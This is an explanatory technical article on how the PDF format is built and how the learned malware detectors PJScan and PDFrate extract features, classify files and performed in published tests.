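# Feature designs of learned PDF malware detectors: PJScan, PDFrate and Hidost

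## How a PDF file is built and how a classifier reads it

The Portable Document Format (PDF) is a file format for documents that should look the same on any screen or printer. Adobe created it in 1993, and ISO (2008) published it as an open standard, ISO 32000-1. Besides text and pictures, a PDF can hold forms, video, attached files, and programs in JavaScript, the scripting language of web pages. From about 2008, attackers made heavy use of these features, sending people PDFs that exploited faults in the viewing software to take over their computers.

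Academic groups responded with programs that learn from examples to tell malicious PDFs from benign ones, including PJScan (2011), PDFrate (2012), SL2013 (2013) and its successor Hidost (2016). All four use static analysis, which means they examine a file without opening it in a viewer or running its code. They differ most in what they measure, and those differences are hard to understand without some knowledge of the PDF format.

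### The parts of the file

A PDF has four parts. The header is a single line with the format version, such as `%PDF-1.7`. The body holds the objects that make up the document. The cross-reference table gives each object's position in bytes from the start of the file. The trailer, at the end, contains the information needed to begin reading the document, so a viewer starts there. It finds the table, gets the number of the object to start with from the trailer's `/Root` entry, looks up that object's position and follows references from there. The order of the objects in the file doesn't affect how the page looks on the screen.

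Šrndić (2017), in *Machine Learning and Security of Non-Executable Files*, a dissertation that covers PJScan, SL2013 and Hidost, lists nine types of object. Five are simple values: true or false, numbers, strings, names and null. A string is text in parentheses, or hexadecimal digits in angle brackets. A name is an identifier that starts with a slash, such as `/Type`. The other four types build on these:

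- An array is an ordered list in square brackets, and its members can be of any type.
- A dictionary, written between `<<` and `>>`, pairs keys with values. The keys must be names. The values can be anything, including further dictionaries.
- A stream is a dictionary followed by a run of bytes, often compressed. Images usually take this form, and so do many longer scripts. The dictionary records how to decode the bytes.
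- An indirect object is any of the above with a number attached, so that other objects can point to it. The line `3 0 obj` opens object 3, and `3 0 R` anywhere else in the file is a reference to it. (The zero is a generation number, a kind of version counter.)

`/Root` points to the Catalog, the document's root dictionary. References lead from the Catalog to the pages, the outline, the forms and any actions the viewer should carry out. The resulting structure is a graph, although people usually picture it as a tree. It can contain loops because any object may refer to any other, including its own parent.

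Two features of the PDF format make it harder to see what a file contains. Since version 1.5, a PDF can pack many small objects into one compressed object stream to save space. Šrndić and Laskov (2013) point out in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* that attackers began using object streams to obscure a document's structure. A name inside an object stream is not legible until a program decompresses the stream. The cross-reference table can also be stored as a stream, as the PDF Association notes in its text of the current standard.

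Software that edits a PDF may save its changes as an incremental update, which adds them to the end of the file with a new cross-reference section and a new trailer, and leaves everything before them untouched. According to VeryPDF's *File Structure*, a copy of a chapter from Adobe's reference manual, a file with several updates has several trailers and can hold several copies of the same object. Deleted objects also stay in the file, and only their cross-reference entries mark them as deleted. A program that counts objects in the raw file will therefore include outdated copies and deleted objects.

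Adobe Reader, the program most attacks targeted, ignores stray characters before the header and can open a file that has no trailer or cross-reference table, as Šrndić reports. But if a cross-reference table exists, Reader skips any object the table doesn't list, according to Maiorca and Biggio (2017), in *Digital Investigation of PDF Files*. The contents of a file therefore depend on the program that reads it, and a detector and a viewer may extract different things.

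### An example file

The file below follows an illustration by Šrndić and Laskov. It omits page contents and byte positions but shows every kind of connection relevant here.

```
%PDF-1.7
1 0 obj
<< /Type /Catalog
   /Pages 3 0 R
   /OpenAction << /S /JavaScript
                  /JS (alert('Hello!');) >> >>
endobj
3 0 obj
<< /Type /Pages
   /Count 2
   /Kids [22 0 R 23 0 R] >>
endobj
22 0 obj
<< /Type /Page
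   /MediaBox [0 0 612 792]
   /Parent 3 0 R
   /Resources ... >>
endobj
23 0 obj
<< /Type /Page
   /MediaBox [0 0 333 444]
   /Parent 3 0 R
   /Resources ... >>
endobj
xref
...
trailer
<< /Root 1 0 R ... >>
startxref
...
%%EOF
```

Object 1 is the Catalog. Its `/Pages` entry refers to object 3, which lists references to two pages in its `/Kids` array. Each page has its size under `/MediaBox` and refers back to object 3 under `/Parent`, which creates a loop. The Catalog and the two pages each refer to object 3 once, for a total of three references.

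The Catalog's other entry, `/OpenAction`, specifies what the viewer does when the user opens the document. Its value is a dictionary inside the Catalog with two keys. `/S` gives the type of action, here JavaScript, and `/JS` holds the program, `alert('Hello!');`, which displays a greeting.

JavaScript generally enters a PDF through an action dictionary of this sort. The required `/S` key can take 18 values, two of which are relevant to scripts. A `/JavaScript` action must have a `/JS` entry, and a `/Rendition` action may have one. The script can sit directly in the dictionary, as it does here, or in a separate stream that `/JS` refers to, where it is usually compressed or encrypted. Besides `/OpenAction`, Šrndić lists several other places where the action can appear, including the Catalog's additional actions (`/AA`), a directory of named scripts that run on opening, the outline, individual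 pages, file attachments and forms. Adobe's XML Forms Architecture (XFA) can also carry scripts, which the main PDF standard does not describe. A short script in a regular place can fetch text from elsewhere in the document and run it as code, so a search of all the regular places may still miss part of the program.

### How malicious PDFs worked, 2008 to 2012

A typical attack in these years used a PDF structured much like the example, with a hostile script in place of the greeting. The victim opened the document from an email or a web page. The open action then started the script, which exploited a flaw in the viewer to run the attacker's machine code with the viewer's permissions. That code installed malware that it either extracted from the document or downloaded.

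Šrndić sorts the faults in Adobe Reader into three classes by their relation to JavaScript. The largest and earliest class consists of bugs in the special JavaScript functions that Adobe provided for PDFs, where the script itself was the exploit. The second consists of faults in other components, such as the decoder for a type of compressed image, that attackers still typically needed JavaScript to exploit. They used it for heap spraying, filling memory with copies of the attack code so that the viewer was likely to run one when the fault diverted its execution. The third and smallest class, which includes a flaw in font handling, involved no JavaScript.

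*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection*, a later survey by Maiorca, Biggio and Giacinto (2019), allows a rough count because it lists the main Adobe Reader vulnerabilities that attackers exploited. Of the twenty with identifiers from 2008 to 2012, the survey assigns ten to JavaScript, seven to ActionScript (the language of Flash animations, which Reader could play inside a PDF) and three to embedded files such as images. The Flash attacks normally also used JavaScript to complete the attack. Šrndić's classification differs slightly, in that it puts an image-decoder fault among those needing JavaScript, while the survey counts it as an embedded-file attack. Under either classification, most of the attacks used JavaScript and a few did not.

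PDF attacks made up 49% of remote exploitation in 2009, according to a figure Šrndić cites. PDFrate's developer wrote in the blog post *Announcing PDFrate Public Service* (2012) that targeted attackers had an almost unbroken supply of PDF zero-days that year, meaning faults the vendor had not yet fixed. Fixes did not end the problem. Xu, Wang and colleagues observed in *A Fast and Precise Malicious PDF Filter* (2012) that most users still ran vulnerable versions of their PDF readers, and that mail servers were less likely to block PDFs.

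Antivirus products relied largely on signatures, which are patterns taken from known malicious files. Signatures work well against copies of files an analyst has already seen but poorly against new variants, which are easy to make using compression and encryption inside the PDF. *Malicious PDF Detection using Metadata and Structural Features* (Smutz and Stavrou, 2012), the paper that introduced PDFrate, describes a test of five common virus scanners on PDFs from a large university's network. No single scanner found all the malicious files, and signature updates kept adding detections until about ten days after collection ended.

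The other defence was dynamic analysis, which means opening the document in a sandbox, a closed and monitored environment, and observing what it does. This handles disguised code much better, because the code has to decode itself to run. But an attack may work only on one version of Reader under one version of Windows, and a sandbox without that combination will miss it. Some malware also waits until the observation is over before acting. Sandboxes are slow, too. In the slides for their 2013 conference talk, Šrndić and Laskov gave 1.5 to 3 seconds per file for MDScan, which extracts a document's scripts and runs them, and roughly 7.5 to 25 seconds for ShellOS, which looks for attack code in memory. Their own static method took 28 milliseconds, fast enough for one machine running continuously to process about three million files a day. At 1.5 seconds per file, the same machine would process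 57,600, too few for a busy mail gateway.

Static classifiers are fast, but they cannot examine anything the document assembles or downloads only when it runs. Their designers accepted this limitation because they expected malicious files to differ from benign ones in other ways too. Smutz and Stavrou argued that any data closely associated with malicious activity can help detection, whether or not the data is itself malicious. For example, a document made only to carry an exploit may have no author's name, few fonts and a single blank page. Such properties are called incidental features because they correlate with malicious files but the attack does not need them. How much a detector relies on them matters a great deal once attackers know about the detector.

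### From file to score

Learned PDF detectors work in three stages, which Maiorca and colleagues call pre-processing, feature extraction and classification. First, a program extracts part of the file, such as its scripts, its keywords or its tree of objects. Then it turns this part into a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that represents the file. The type `/Page` occurs twice in the example file, so a count feature for it would be 2, and a binary feature, which records only presence or absence, would be 1. Finally, a learning algorithm uses the vectors of many files with known labels to fit a rule that separates malicious from benign files, and applies the rule to new files.

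Feature extraction is a function φ that maps a file *z* to a vector *x* = φ(*z*) of *d* numbers. Training uses pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *y*ᵢ is +1 for a malicious file and −1 for a benign one, and produces a scoring function *f*. The detector flags a new file if *f*(φ(*z*)) reaches a threshold, such as zero. Two files with the same vector always get the same score, however much they differ otherwise, so no learning algorithm can tell them apart.

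The labels are somewhat suspect because nobody can inspect hundreds of thousands of PDFs by hand, so researchers mostly use the verdicts of antivirus products. Šrndić and Laskov took files from VirusTotal, a website that runs uploads through dozens of antivirus engines. They labeled a file malicious if at least five engines flagged it and benign if none did, and they discarded the files in between because too many of those labels were unreliable. Discarding them is sensible for training, but it also removes from the test many of the files that a detector would probably have the most trouble with.

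Two numbers summarise performance. The true positive rate is the share of malicious files that the detector catches:

TPR = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it wrongly flags:

FPR = false positives / (false positives + true negatives)

A low false positive rate is especially important because benign files are much more common than malicious ones. Smutz and Stavrou tested on university traffic with a few targeted attacks added, a collection of 99,703 benign files and 297 malicious ones. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 997 false alarms on that collection, more than three for every malicious file. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more malicious files through.

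The choice of test files also matters. In cross-validation, researchers split one collection into parts, train on all but one, test on the remaining part, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Each file gets a verdict from a model that was not trained on it, but the training files may be as recent as the test files. Training on older files and testing on newer ones is a harder test and closer to real use, because attackers keep changing their methods.

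These detectors use three families of learning algorithm. A decision tree tests one feature at a time, such as whether the file has an open action, and each result leads to another test or to a verdict. A person can follow the tests to see why the tree flagged a file. The training procedure picks the tests that best separate the labelled examples.

A random forest consists of many decision trees that vote. Each tree is trained on its own random sample of the training files and can use only a few randomly chosen features at each branching point, so the trees make different mistakes. The score is the share of trees that vote "malicious". The usual threshold is one half, and an operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise it.

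A support vector machine treats each vector as a point in space and looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. In the simplest case, the boundary is flat and the score is *w*·*x* − ρ, where *w* holds one weight per feature and ρ is a constant. With a kernel, a function that measures how similar two files are, the boundary can curve. The score of a new file then depends on its similarity to selected training examples, called support vectors. A one-class version needs only malicious examples. It draws a sphere around most of them and classifies any file outside it as benign.

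The detectors differ in their feature map φ. PJScan extracts a document's JavaScript and encodes it as sequences of lexical tokens, the smallest syntactic units of a program, such as a name, a bracket or a string. PDFrate searches the raw file for keywords and metadata and converts them into counts and other measurements. SL2013 and Hidost parse the file and record its structural paths, the sequences of dictionary keys that lead from the Catalog to the leaves of the object tree.

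## PJScan: JavaScript as sequences of lexical tokens

Pavel Laskov and Nedim Šrndić of the University of Tübingen published PJScan in 2011. Since most PDF attacks of the time used JavaScript, they designed it to examine only a document's scripts. They expected malicious scripts to differ lexically from benign ones, in the kinds of symbols they contain and the order of those symbols. Šrndić's dissertation describes the design in detail. Cujo, a slightly earlier detector for malicious web pages, had encoded scripts in much the same way, but scripts in PDFs are also hard to extract, and benign ones are rare.

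### Finding the scripts

PJScan opens a file with Poppler, an open-source library for reading and displaying PDFs. It starts at the Catalog and checks the usual places for scripts. When it finds an action with a `/JS` entry, it retrieves the script, following a reference to another object if necessary, and undoes any compression and text encoding. In the example file, it goes from the Catalog to `/OpenAction` and extracts `alert('Hello!');`.

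Searching the raw file for the characters `/JS`, as some analysis tools did, would take less computation. Šrndić rejected this method because a compressed object stream hides the keyword, and because a file with several saved revisions can yield the same script several times.

To save time, PJScan fully decodes only the objects in which script actions can occur. In Šrndić's speed test, with eight processes running at once, PJScan averaged 23 milliseconds per file, and extraction accounted for 88% of the total time. However, the restricted search can miss scripts. If PJScan finds no script in a file, it gives no score, and if it finds only some of the scripts, the others have no effect on the feature vector.

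### From script to vector

The next step splits each script into lexical tokens. PJScan uses SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript interpreter from Mozilla, which Laskov and Šrndić modified to stop as soon as it has produced the tokens. The code therefore never runs. SpiderMonkey represents each kind of token by an integer between −1 (an error) and 85. The script in the example file has five tokens, leaving aside the marker for the end of the file:

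| Text in the script | Token | Value |
|---|---|---|
| `alert` | NAME | 29 |
| `(` | left parenthesis | 27 |
| `'Hello!'` | STRING | 31 |
| `)` | right parenthesis | 28 |
| `;` | semicolon | 2 |

Scripts vary in length but feature vectors cannot, so PJScan slides a window of four tokens along the sequence and treats each 4-gram as one feature. The example has two of them, NAME ( STRING ) and ( STRING ) ;. A 4-gram of tokens *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* gets the index

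*t*(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) = *a*·2²⁴ + *b*·2¹⁶ + *c*·2⁸ + *d*

This amounts to writing each token as eight bits and reading the four together as one 32-bit number. For the first 4-gram in the example,

*t*(29, 27, 31, 28) = 29·2²⁴ + 27·2¹⁶ + 31·2⁸ + 28 = 488,316,700

and the other one, (27, 31, 28, 2), gets index 455,023,618.

The vector has 2³² positions, about 4.3 billion, but nearly all of them are always zero. SpiderMonkey's 87 token values can form only about 57 million different 4-grams, and one of the models Šrndić trained gave weight to just 4,055 of them.

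If a document contains several scripts, PJScan adds up their 4-gram counts. It then sets every count above zero to 1, making the features binary, and scales the vector to Euclidean length 1. In a file with *k* different 4-grams, each of the corresponding positions holds 1/√*k*. The vector for the example file has 1/√2, or about 0.707, at positions 488,316,700 and 455,023,618, and zero everywhere else.

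Setting the counts to 1 removes repetition, which is very common in benign PDFs. Many of the benign files in Šrndić's collection held hundreds of tiny scripts like `this.zoom=100;this.pagenum=39`. That line contains six different 4-grams, so a document with three hundred variations of it has the same vector as a document with one.

Laskov and Šrndić also tried adding nine custom tokens that they considered typical of malicious scripts. Five of these sort strings by length, with limits at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 characters. The other four mark calls to `unescape()`, `fromCharCode()`, `eval()` and `setTimeOut()`. Attackers used functions like `fromCharCode()` to turn encoded text back into code, and `eval()` or `setTimeOut()` to run it. With the custom tokens, the six-character string in the example would fall into the shortest class, and its value would be 101 instead of 31.

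### What the encoding discards

SpiderMonkey turns every identifier into the token `NAME`, whether it is `alert`, `eval` or a variable called `x`. Šrndić calls this effect identifier erasure. The tokens also omit the contents of strings. Without the custom tokens, a script that displays a greeting and one that passes a string of hostile code to `eval()` are both encoded as `NAME ( STRING ) ;`, so PJScan cannot distinguish them.

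There is a good reason to accept this loss. Attackers often gave every copy of a script new, random names, which defeats a signature based on the text but leaves the tokens unchanged. One real malicious script in the dissertation has a variable called `lBvXSUfYYL7RK`, and any other name would produce the same sequence. Some disguises even leave traces of their own. The same script splits the word "eval" across two strings and joins them with a plus sign, which adds a STRING + STRING pattern to the tokens. (It also means that the custom token for `eval()` would not appear there, since no call to `eval()` is visible in the text.)

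Many different scripts reduce to the same token sequence. The collection contained 341,517 scripts. Counting each batch separately, Šrndić found 35,990 different script texts but only 6,419 different token sequences. The 16,239 files with JavaScript had 3,243 different feature vectors, so an average of five files shared each one. Some of this repetition is due to attackers and software makers reusing code.

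Whether the merging does harm depends on how often malicious and benign files end up with the same encoding. Šrndić inspected by hand the 960 files with JavaScript that no antivirus engine had flagged, and found no case in which files with the same token sequences needed different labels. He did not check the much larger set of flagged files this way, so flagged and unflagged files could still share token sequences.

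The function names that PJScan erases carry useful information. *Lux0R* (Corona, Maiorca and colleagues, 2014) describes a detector based on a script's references to the functions available to it. The paper reports excellent accuracy, including on attacks against vulnerabilities absent from the training data.

### Learning from malicious files only

PJScan uses a one-class support vector machine trained only on malicious files. Laskov and Šrndić chose it because they had few benign scripts. Their collection included 40,251 files that no antivirus engine flagged, but PJScan found JavaScript in only 960 of them. Confirming that these scripts were harmless meant reading them. Malicious scripts were plentiful, and antivirus verdicts were enough to label them.

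Training finds the centre *c* and radius *R* of the sphere around the malicious vectors, and a parameter ν sets the largest share of them that may fall outside. PJScan labels a new file *x* malicious if its distance from the centre, ‖*x* − *c*‖, is at most *R*, and benign otherwise. This reverses the usual practice in anomaly detection, where the model describes normal data and flags anything unusual.

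A short calculation shows what the distance measures, at least for a plain sphere without a kernel. Since every vector has length 1,

‖*x* − *c*‖² = 1 + ‖*c*‖² − 2 *x*·*c*

Only the term *x*·*c* depends on the file. For a file with *k* different 4-grams, it equals the sum of the centre's weights for those 4-grams, divided by √*k*. PJScan therefore flags a file if its 4-grams overlap enough with those common in malicious scripts.

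This procedure does not compare malicious scripts with benign ones, so a 4-gram that is common in malicious scripts gets a high weight even if it is just as common in all JavaScript. The highest-weighted 4-grams were ordinary programming patterns such as function calls. The method works to the extent that benign PDFs contain very little real programming. It also depends on correctly labeled training files, since an attacker who can add files to the training set can move the sphere.

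Šrndić concedes that learning from both classes may be the better approach, but says there were too few benign scripts to test this. The shortage may have been less of an obstacle than it seemed. Two years later, he and Laskov trained SL2013 on both classes in an experiment with only 906 benign files containing JavaScript. SL2013 worked well, although its encoding was very different from PJScan's.

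### The test on VirusTotal files

The test collection consisted of 65,942 PDFs that VirusTotal held on three dates between November 2010 and February 2011. Of these, 25,691 had been flagged by at least one antivirus engine. PJScan extracted JavaScript from 15,279 of the flagged files, or 59%, compared with 2.4% of the unflagged files. Hand inspection showed that 52 of the 960 unflagged files with JavaScript were malicious. These 52 served as novel attacks because every engine on VirusTotal had missed them.

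Šrndić divided the flagged files into halves, trained on one and tested on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. For comparison, he submitted the files with JavaScript to Wepawet, a web service that analysed them partly by running the scripts in a sandbox.

| | Known attacks caught | Novel attacks caught | False positives, benign files with JavaScript | False positives, all benign files |
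|---|---|---|---|---|
| PJScan, SpiderMonkey's tokens only | 84.80% | 71.15% | 16.35% | 0.37% |
| PJScan with custom tokens | 85.17% | 71.15% | 17.35% | 0.39% |
| Wepawet | 63.60% | 90.38% | 0% | 0% |

The custom tokens, which encode expert knowledge, added little to the plain syntax. They raised detection of known attacks by less than half a percentage point and false positives among benign files with JavaScript by one percentage point.

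The 85% figure needs two qualifications. First, it is about what one would expect from the settings, because Šrndić set ν to 0.15, which allows up to 15% of the malicious training files to lie outside the sphere, and a test half drawn from the same collection should behave similarly. Second, he chose this value and the length of four tokens by trying combinations and keeping the best trade-off, and he mentions no separate set of files for that search.

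The 85% also excludes every flagged file without an extracted script. If those count as misses, PJScan detected about half of the 25,691. Counting them all as misses is probably too harsh, because a single antivirus verdict is weak evidence and some of the attacks used no JavaScript. But the share of flagged files that yielded a script was 87% in November, 17% in January and 65% in February, so the fraction of malicious PDFs that PJScan can classify depends heavily on which attacks are circulating that month.

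PJScan wrongly flagged about 157 benign files, and the two false positive rates in the table divide that number by different totals. It is 17.35% of the 908 benign files with JavaScript, but only 0.39% of the roughly 40,200 benign files overall, because files without scripts count as correct verdicts. An operator would care about the lower rate, which Šrndić translates into 1.7 false alarms a day on this collection for the version without custom tokens. The higher rate is a better measure of the encoding and the learner, and it's poor. An organisation whose documents make heavy use of scripted forms would have a false positive rate far above 0.39%.

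Wepawet had no false positives and caught more of the novel attacks, but missed over a third of the known ones. Šrndić suspects it had trouble extracting the scripts.

### The eleven near-identical misses

PJScan missed 15 of the 52 novel attacks, and 11 of those 15 files were nearly identical. Each of the 11 had a one-line script in a standard location for JavaScript. The script took a string from the document's Info dictionary, which normally holds metadata such as the author's name and the creation date, and ran it as code through `setTimeOut()`. The attack itself was in that string, and PJScan does not search the Info dictionary.

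The 11 scripts differed only in the name of the metadata entry. Identifier erasure removes that difference, so all 11 had the same token sequence and got the same verdict. PJScan caught 37 of the other 41 novel attacks, or 90%, about the same as Wepawet's rate on the full set. With only 52 files, a single family of attacks can move the result by almost twenty percentage points, so neither 71% nor 90% is a reliable estimate.

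The detection rate for novel attacks was the same with and without the custom token for `setTimeOut()`. This is probably because one suspicious call in a very short script adds little overlap with the learner's centre, which mostly describes whole programs.

Malicious PDFs outside this family also stored code in metadata. Smutz and Stavrou describe a 2 KB malicious file, found in web traffic, that kept its script in an object labelled as the "Creator" entry. The object made up 70% of the document.

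Šrndić considers the problem a limit of static analysis in general, although a programmer can extend the extractor to cover each hiding place once it is known.

### How much depends on extraction

Later tests by other groups show that PJScan's performance depends mostly on the extractor. Smutz and Stavrou compared it with PDFrate in 2012. They trained PJScan on 5,000 malicious files from Contagio, a public malware collection, and then applied it to those files and to the newer ones from their university's network. PJScan could classify 85% of the malicious training files and got 9% of those wrong. On the university's malicious files, it could classify only 17%, about 50 out of 297, and got 36% of those wrong. (They give the total detection rate on the university files as 3%, but their other figures imply about 11%.)

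Smutz and Stavrou found that many of the files PJScan couldn't classify did contain JavaScript, either in metadata or in damaged parts of the document that Poppler did not parse correctly. Both cases were more common in the newer files. Their sample of 297 files was small, and they were promoting a rival method that needs no parser, but other tests had similar results. *Advanced Detection Tool for PDF Threats* (Jerome, Marchal and colleagues, 2013) used files about two years newer than PJScan's training data. According to Šrndić, PJScan could process only 3.9% of them, though it classified about 82% of those correctly.

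In their 2013 paper on SL2013, Šrndić and Laskov compared it with PJScan on 30,157 malicious files from VirusTotal and 906 benign files found through Google, using only files from which PJScan could extract JavaScript. PJScan caught 71.94% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged one benign file (0.11%). SL2013 with a support vector machine caught 99.97% and wrongly flagged 12 benign files (1.32%), but it had the advantage of learning from both malicious and benign files.

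PJScan missed 8,462 malicious files in that experiment even though it had extracted a script from every one. The 2013 paper attributes this to "intricate obfuscations". The dissertation attributes it to scripts in XFA forms, which PJScan did not read, and code loaded only at runtime. If that is right, PJScan often extracted a script from these files but missed the malicious one.

Ignoring the rest of the document can also be an advantage, because the harmless pages around a script don't change its tokens. Šrndić cites a study by Davide Maiorca and co-workers in which PJScan did better than newer detectors at finding malicious JavaScript that the researchers had inserted into benign PDFs. But PJScan missed attacks embedded in the document as a separate program or a second PDF, because it did not open embedded files.

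Carmony, Zhang and colleagues (2016) give the most direct evidence on extraction in *Extract Me If You Can*. They modified Adobe Reader to record each script it was about to run, and used it in place of PJScan's extractor, keeping the tokens, 4-grams and learner the same. They tested on VirusTotal files from which at least one of several extraction tools had obtained JavaScript, 1,453 of them malicious. The original PJScan detected 68.34% of the malicious files, compared with 96.04% using scripts from Reader 9.5.0 and 94.02% using scripts from Reader 11.0.08.

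The original extractor had obtained scripts from only 1,021 of the 1,453 malicious files. PJScan's 68.34% detection rate on all 1,453 files amounts to 993 detections, or about 97% of the files with extracted scripts. Almost all the files it missed were ones from which the extractor had obtained no script.

These percentages are not all based on the same files. Carmony and colleagues excluded files that the Reader version in use could not open, reasoning that an organisation can safely block them. For version 9.5.0, this removed only 12 malicious files, and PJScan's rate would still be about 95% if they counted as misses. Version 11.0.08 could open only 1,021 of the malicious files, partly because Adobe had fixed the flaws that older attacks relied on. PJScan caught around 960 of those, slightly fewer than the original PJScan caught in the full set. The evidence that the better extractor improves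 detection therefore comes from the result for version 9.5.0.

The later tests also cast doubt on the false positive rate of 17%. Among benign files that PJScan could classify, Smutz and Stavrou measured an error rate of 1%, and the 2013 comparison gave 0.11%. Carmony and colleagues found 0.18% for the original version, although their benign set included files from which PJScan's own extractor may have extracted nothing. It is unclear why the rate in the first test was so much higher. That test used files from VirusTotal, where benign scripts might look more like malicious ones because people upload files they find suspicious, but Carmony and colleagues used VirusTotal files too. The later tests may instead have used a smaller sphere, which would also help explain why PJScan caught fewer malicious files in the 2013 comparison.

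Using Reader as the extractor is slower. Carmony and colleagues measured an average of 3.93 seconds per file, compared with 0.05 seconds for PJScan's extractor, mainly because they had to restore a clean virtual machine after each document. The Reader-based extractor also runs the scripts it records, so the combined system is no longer static, and the extractor reproduces the behaviour of only one version of Reader at a time.

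## PDFrate: metadata and counts from the raw file

PJScan missed malicious files mainly because it could not extract their scripts. PDFrate avoids this problem by searching the raw bytes of a PDF for keywords and metadata entries instead of parsing the document. It converts the results into 202 numbers. Charles Smutz started the project in 2009. He wrote in *Announcing PDFrate Public Service* that he designed it to find documents used in targeted attacks, and that it turned out to work on ordinary criminal malware too. He and Angelos Stavrou of George Mason University published the method in 2012. A public website let anyone submit files for a score.

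### Searching without parsing

The search uses regular expressions, which are patterns that describe text. Many features depend only on where the matches are. For example, PDFrate counts the matches for `/Font` and measures a stream's length as the distance from `stream` to the next `endstream`. For other features, it reads a value beside the match, such as the dimensions of a page or the characters of the title.

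Smutz and Stavrou wrote their own extraction program because existing tools failed on malformed documents, which Adobe Reader may still open. Their program uses a text search, which works even when a file is malformed, so it produces a feature vector for every document. PDFrate could therefore score all 100,000 files in the university test, including the many that PJScan could not classify.

The method also works on encrypted documents, because PDF encryption applies to each object or stream separately and leaves the structure legible. Smutz and Stavrou claim that encryption doesn't affect metadata extraction either, but this is doubtful for text entries such as titles. Titles are strings, and Šrndić notes that a PDF's strings may be encrypted. If a title is encrypted, its length and character counts would describe the encrypted text.

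Skipping the parser has two main drawbacks. The first is that PDFrate cannot read compressed object streams, as Šrndić points out. If the example file's objects were inside such a stream, PDFrate would count no `/JS` or `/JavaScript` markers. It would still register the object stream, but harmless PDFs use object streams too.

The other drawback is that incremental updates inflate the counts. If an update changes the second page of the example file, the file then has two copies of object 23. PDFrate therefore counts five objects instead of four, and three pages even though the viewer shows two.

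Smutz and Stavrou called their extraction "fast and loose" and accepted the errors. They required only that the same file always give the same numbers. A learning algorithm can use an inflated page count if the inflation is typical of one class. PDFrate also uses some of the ambiguity. When a document contains several titles, a feature records how often the values differ, and PDFrate does not try to work out which is valid.

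### The features

An earlier technical report by Smutz and Stavrou names 135 features. The final paper increased the number to 202 and described only some of them. The 135 fall into these groups:

| Group | Features | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata characters | 48 | Length, and numbers of lower-case letters, capitals, digits, dots and other characters, for six text entries and two document identifiers |
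| Keyword counts | 23 | Markers for objects, streams, pages, fonts, forms, scripts and actions, including seven counts of obfuscated keywords |
| Positions | 15 | Where page, form, box, image and end-of-file markers occur, relative to the file's length |
| Mismatches | 12 | Differences between the two identifiers, or between repeated values of one metadata entry |
| Dates | 8 | Creation and modification times, time zones, and the gaps between them |
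| Images | 8 | Number of images in five size classes, total pixels, differing dimensions |
| Page boxes | 7 | Number of A4, US letter, legal and other sizes |
| Object and stream lengths | 6 | Shortest, longest and average |
| Ratios | 6 | For example, pages relative to file size |
| File size and PDF version | 2 | |

More than a third of these features are character counts of metadata. The six text entries are the title, author, subject, keywords, creator (the program used to write the document) and producer (the program that converted it to PDF).

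The 67 unpublished features probably add little. Šrndić reimplemented the 135 known ones, and his copy gave scores similar to the online service's. The cross-validated error on Smutz and Stavrou's training files was also about the same with 135 features (0.11% to 0.13%) as with 202 (0.14%).

Several features recur in later work on PDFrate:

- `count_font` is the number of `/Font` markers in the raw file. It is not the number of different fonts, because a document can mention the same font many times.
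- `count_js` is the number of `/JS` markers. A separate feature, `count_javascript`, counts `/JavaScript`.
- `count_stream_diff` is the number of `stream` markers minus the number of `endstream` markers. It should be zero in a well-formed file.
- `pos_box_max` is the position of the last box marker, such as `/MediaBox`, as a share of the file's length.
- `producer_len` is the number of characters in the producer entry.
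- `pdfid0_mismatch` reflects how many different values of the first document identifier the file contains. A PDF normally has two identifiers. Editing software should change the second one with each revision and never the first, so there is usually only one value. More than one suggests that someone assembled or edited the file with unusual tools.

PDFrate uses the length of the author's name, not the name itself, because Smutz and Stavrou wanted to avoid relying on specific strings. The author field can contain traces of a particular attacker, and a classifier that learned the name would recognise only that attacker's old files. For the same reason, they left out features tied to a single vulnerability. One example in the technical report is images in the JBIG2 format, which would have helped the classifier catch one known exploit and little else.

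Measuring lengths and character types does not fully remove this problem. One of the attacks that Smutz and Stavrou analysed opened a harmless decoy document whose producer entry was `PDFlib 7.0.3 (C++/Win32)`. That entry has a `producer_len` of 24, with five lower-case letters, five capitals, five digits and nine other characters, two of them dots. Few other producer entries will have all these values, so a decision tree that combines several of them can come close to recognising one version of one program.

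Smutz and Stavrou chose the features by hand. According to the technical report, they started by reading documents of each class, then examined the files that the classifier got wrong and added features that would separate them, repeating this until the error was very low. They do not specify which files they used for this. If these included the test files, the reported error rates are somewhat too low.

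### Values for the example file and for real attacks

Some of PDFrate's values for the example file follow directly from its visible part:

| Feature | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `count_obj` | 4 | Objects 1, 3, 22 and 23 |
| `count_javascript` | 1 | The type of the open action |
| `count_js` | 1 | The key that holds the script |
| `count_action` | 1 | `/OpenAction` |
| `count_font` | 0 | No `/Font` marker |
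| `count_stream_diff` | 0 | No streams |
| `count_box_letter` | 1 | 612 by 792 points is US letter size |
| `count_box_other` | 1 | 333 by 444 points is not a standard size |
| `producer_len` | 0 | No producer entry |

In a full document, the omitted `/Resources` entries would normally list fonts, so `count_font` would be higher. The position features also need the complete file. If the last `/MediaBox` started at byte 9,000 of 10,000, `pos_box_max` would be 0.9.

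The counts depend on the exact search patterns. The example file has two pages, but a search for `/Page` would return four because it also matches `/Pages`, which occurs twice. When Šrndić reimplemented the features, he had to refine his patterns until his counts agreed with the output of the online service.

He also lists some values for a real malicious file of 2,726 bytes. It had 14 object markers but only 11 end-of-object markers, one stream and three `/JavaScript` markers. It had no font, image or page markers, no author and no dates, which his program records as −1. Its only form marker was at 0.0704 of the file's length, about 192 bytes from the start. Together, these values indicate a file with almost nothing to display, though none of them describes the exploit.

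Other attacks look more like ordinary documents. Smutz and Stavrou examined two files that exploited the same flaw in Adobe Reader. One was the 2 KB file with its script in the "Creator" entry, and every tree in the forest voted it malicious. The other was a 4 MB attachment to a targeted email. It had font objects and a news text about American financial reform, which the victim would never have seen. It also contained a stream marked as compressed that held encrypted malware instead of valid compressed data, along with a decoy PDF about a luxury train in Africa. 84.4% of the trees voted this file malicious, so the ordinary content lowered the score but not enough to hide the file.

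### The random forest

PDFrate's classifier is a random forest of 1,000 trees. At each branching point, the training procedure draws 43 of the 202 features at random and picks the best test among them. The usual defaults are 500 trees and the square root of the number of features, here about 14. Smutz and Stavrou found that twice as many trees and three times as many features worked best.

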